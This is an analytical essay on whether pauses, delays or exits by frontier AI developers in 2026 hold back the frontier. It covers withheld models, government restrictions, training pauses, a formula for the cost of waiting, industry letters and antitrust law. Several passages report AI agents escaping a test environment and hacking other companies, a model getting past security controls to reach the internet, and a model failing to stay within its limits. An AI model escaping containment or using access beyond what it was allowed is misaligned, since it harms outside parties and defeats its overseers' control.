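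OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and Transformer judged it nearly as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos model. If that is right, the public could use a similar capability about two months after Anthropic began holding Mythos back, so Anthropic's four-month delay kept the capability off the market for at most that long. The effect was probably shorter, because even without the delay Anthropic would have needed some time to test Mythos before selling it.

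OpenAI would probably have released GPT-5.5 whatever Anthropic did. Developers take months to train a model, so OpenAI had almost certainly begun work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic disclosed Mythos. An oil company, by contrast, drills more because a competitor's exit has raised the price.

Even a two-month delay can matter if people use it well. Anthropic reported that Mythos found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software during the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a defensive programme. Software makers could start repairing those flaws before a similar model reached the public, although Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos found flaws faster than software makers could patch them.

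Anthropic kept using Mythos internally. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the typical respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. A developer that holds back a product can therefore lose sales without slowing its research.

The second withdrawal of finished models was involuntary. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. To comply, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's best public model was about 20 days behind Fable 5, so customers who switched lost little.

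Officials then decided that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, had capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. They forced OpenAI to delay the full release and offer the model in restricted tiers. Their judgement is evidence that a rival could soon match the suspended models. But officials also restricted GPT-5.6, and they might not restrict a rival's model if a developer left voluntarily. None of these reports shows where Anthropic's customers went in the meantime.

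### Stopping training

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The main pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but the company's largest planned run was delayed until 28 August.

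The day after Heath's report, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the whole frontier looked "sort of paused", although no companies had formally agreed to slow down. If that was right, rivals had not rushed to take advantage of OpenAI's pause. But the typical leading model stays in front for seven weeks, so a few quiet weeks are normal.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it was close to Anthropic's best public model. Such comparisons can't show the effect of the two-week pause, because two weeks of progress adds only about half a point on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error.

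Later in September, an OpenAI model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its limits in tests.

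Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Tech Trenches. When the leading developers all released new flagship models in November, OpenAI's was still close to Anthropic's.

These releases don't show how far the pauses set OpenAI back, because the models that came out in the autumn depended largely on work done months before. A delay in training affects later models, and outsiders can't measure that delay without knowing OpenAI's original schedule.

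A pause is also a poor test of an exit because the developer keeps its resources. OpenAI moved some of its staff and computing power to safety work rather than leaving them to competitors, and its customers could still use its existing models. Rivals therefore had little of the chance to grow at OpenAI's expense that a shutdown would give them.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. He said the company wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

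Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged they would make up for some of the lost time. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

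Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date, and only it decides when the work is good enough. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before it sold shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, and a company can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus.

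Amodei announced a second restriction. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the whole industry, and attributes the difference to competition.

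The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose that it raises the speed by a fraction g and the company waits T days. The delay is then

T × g ÷ (1 + g).

If the new model makes research 10 percent faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by about 1.3 days and a 90-day wait by about eight. UNN reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a single new model produced all of that gain, a 14-day wait would set research back by about a week and a 90-day wait by about a month and a half. The rule therefore has little effect now, but it would have more if each new model sped up research more.

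Anthropic accepted a wait of only 14 days on its own, which is weak evidence that it expects rivals to use any time it gives up. But Amodei described the rule as an experiment and said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

### How much a pause or an exit could delay

A pause by the leading developer can delay the frontier only until the runner-up catches up. If the two advance at the same speed, the delay is the length of the pause or the time by which the runner-up trails, whichever is shorter. A pause by a developer behind the leader doesn't delay the frontier unless that developer would have taken the lead.

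| | Runner-up 20 days behind | Seven weeks behind | Four months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause by the leader | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Six-week pause by the leader | 20 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Leader leaves for good | 20 days | 49 days | about 120 days |

The gaps come from the Epoch AI index figures given earlier: how far OpenAI trailed Anthropic in September, how long the median model stayed in the lead, and how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged. The last row includes only the initial delay, not the slower progress that would follow if rivals couldn't reuse the departed developer's chips and staff.

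These measures suggest that one leading developer's exit would at first set the frontier back by weeks or a few months. An exit could have made a larger difference in 2023, when GPT-4 had no close competitor.

Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy. If every developer that keeps its weights private shut down, users would still have a model about four months behind the best. Further progress would depend on whether Moonshot and other open developers kept training models, and on how much they had relied on methods from the developers that shut down.

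The table also leaves out influence. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's example leads others to take similar precautions. He writes that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. He also acknowledges that staying ahead of rivals speeds up the field. If the example worked, one developer's delay could lead other developers to delay too, and L could fall below zero.

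The events of 2026 offer little support for this. OpenAI paused twice before Anthropic announced its delay, each time after an incident involving its own models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, so both companies were partly reacting to the same accident. OpenAI's leaders published an essay a few hours after Amodei's in November, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This is weaker evidence of influence than another training delay would have been.

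### Asking governments to slow everyone down

In late July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). Amodei was among them, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

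The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to slow progress deliberately. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not call for a pause. The letter shows that many people inside these companies believe one company can't safely slow down alone. The signatories know the competition well, but they offered no estimate of how quickly others would catch up.

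One obstacle to a joint pause is checking that everyone has stopped. Anthropic says a meaningful pause needs several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and to be able to verify that the others have stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the temptation to cheat is strong because a developer that did so could take the lead.

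In September Amodei proposed that each company give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could report whether the company was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step and agreed in October to let METR carry out evaluations.

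In November Amodei asked Congress to write such measures into law, including the 60-to-90-day wait. A rule that bound every American developer would remove the runner-up's chance to overtake during the wait. But it wouldn't bind developers abroad, and Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Some critics want American developers to pause first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Such a pause would be valuable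 mainly for the agreement it might bring, so the delay in the table would be a poor measure of its value.

### Whether developers may lawfully agree to pause

A joint pause would prevent rivals from replacing one another's work. But such agreements are suspect under American competition law, because companies that jointly limit supply usually do so to raise prices.

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat some as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this category, and a court might see a joint pause as one.

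The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself to pause, because there is no agreement, and high if developers sign a contract to stop together. Felstead also considers a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and tells everyone to stop when one proves dangerous. He thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. To prove an illegal agreement, a plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices and penalties that would make the pause work.

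Developers could argue that they were protecting the public, but that defence failed in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the risk is catastrophic and falls on people who aren't customers. A company testing that defence would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

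By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. The Justice Department was more open to talks. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern but suggested that existing law already left room for safety cooperation (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*).

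The 2014 guidance Woodward alluded to lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, but the Mondaq article points out that it doesn't necessarily extend to agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight similarly concludes that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects only partial protection.

Private plaintiffs can also sue, whatever federal officials decide. In the third quarter of 2026 a new lawsuit accused leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

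Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability. A company that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with its competitors, and a rival can't lawfully continue in its place.
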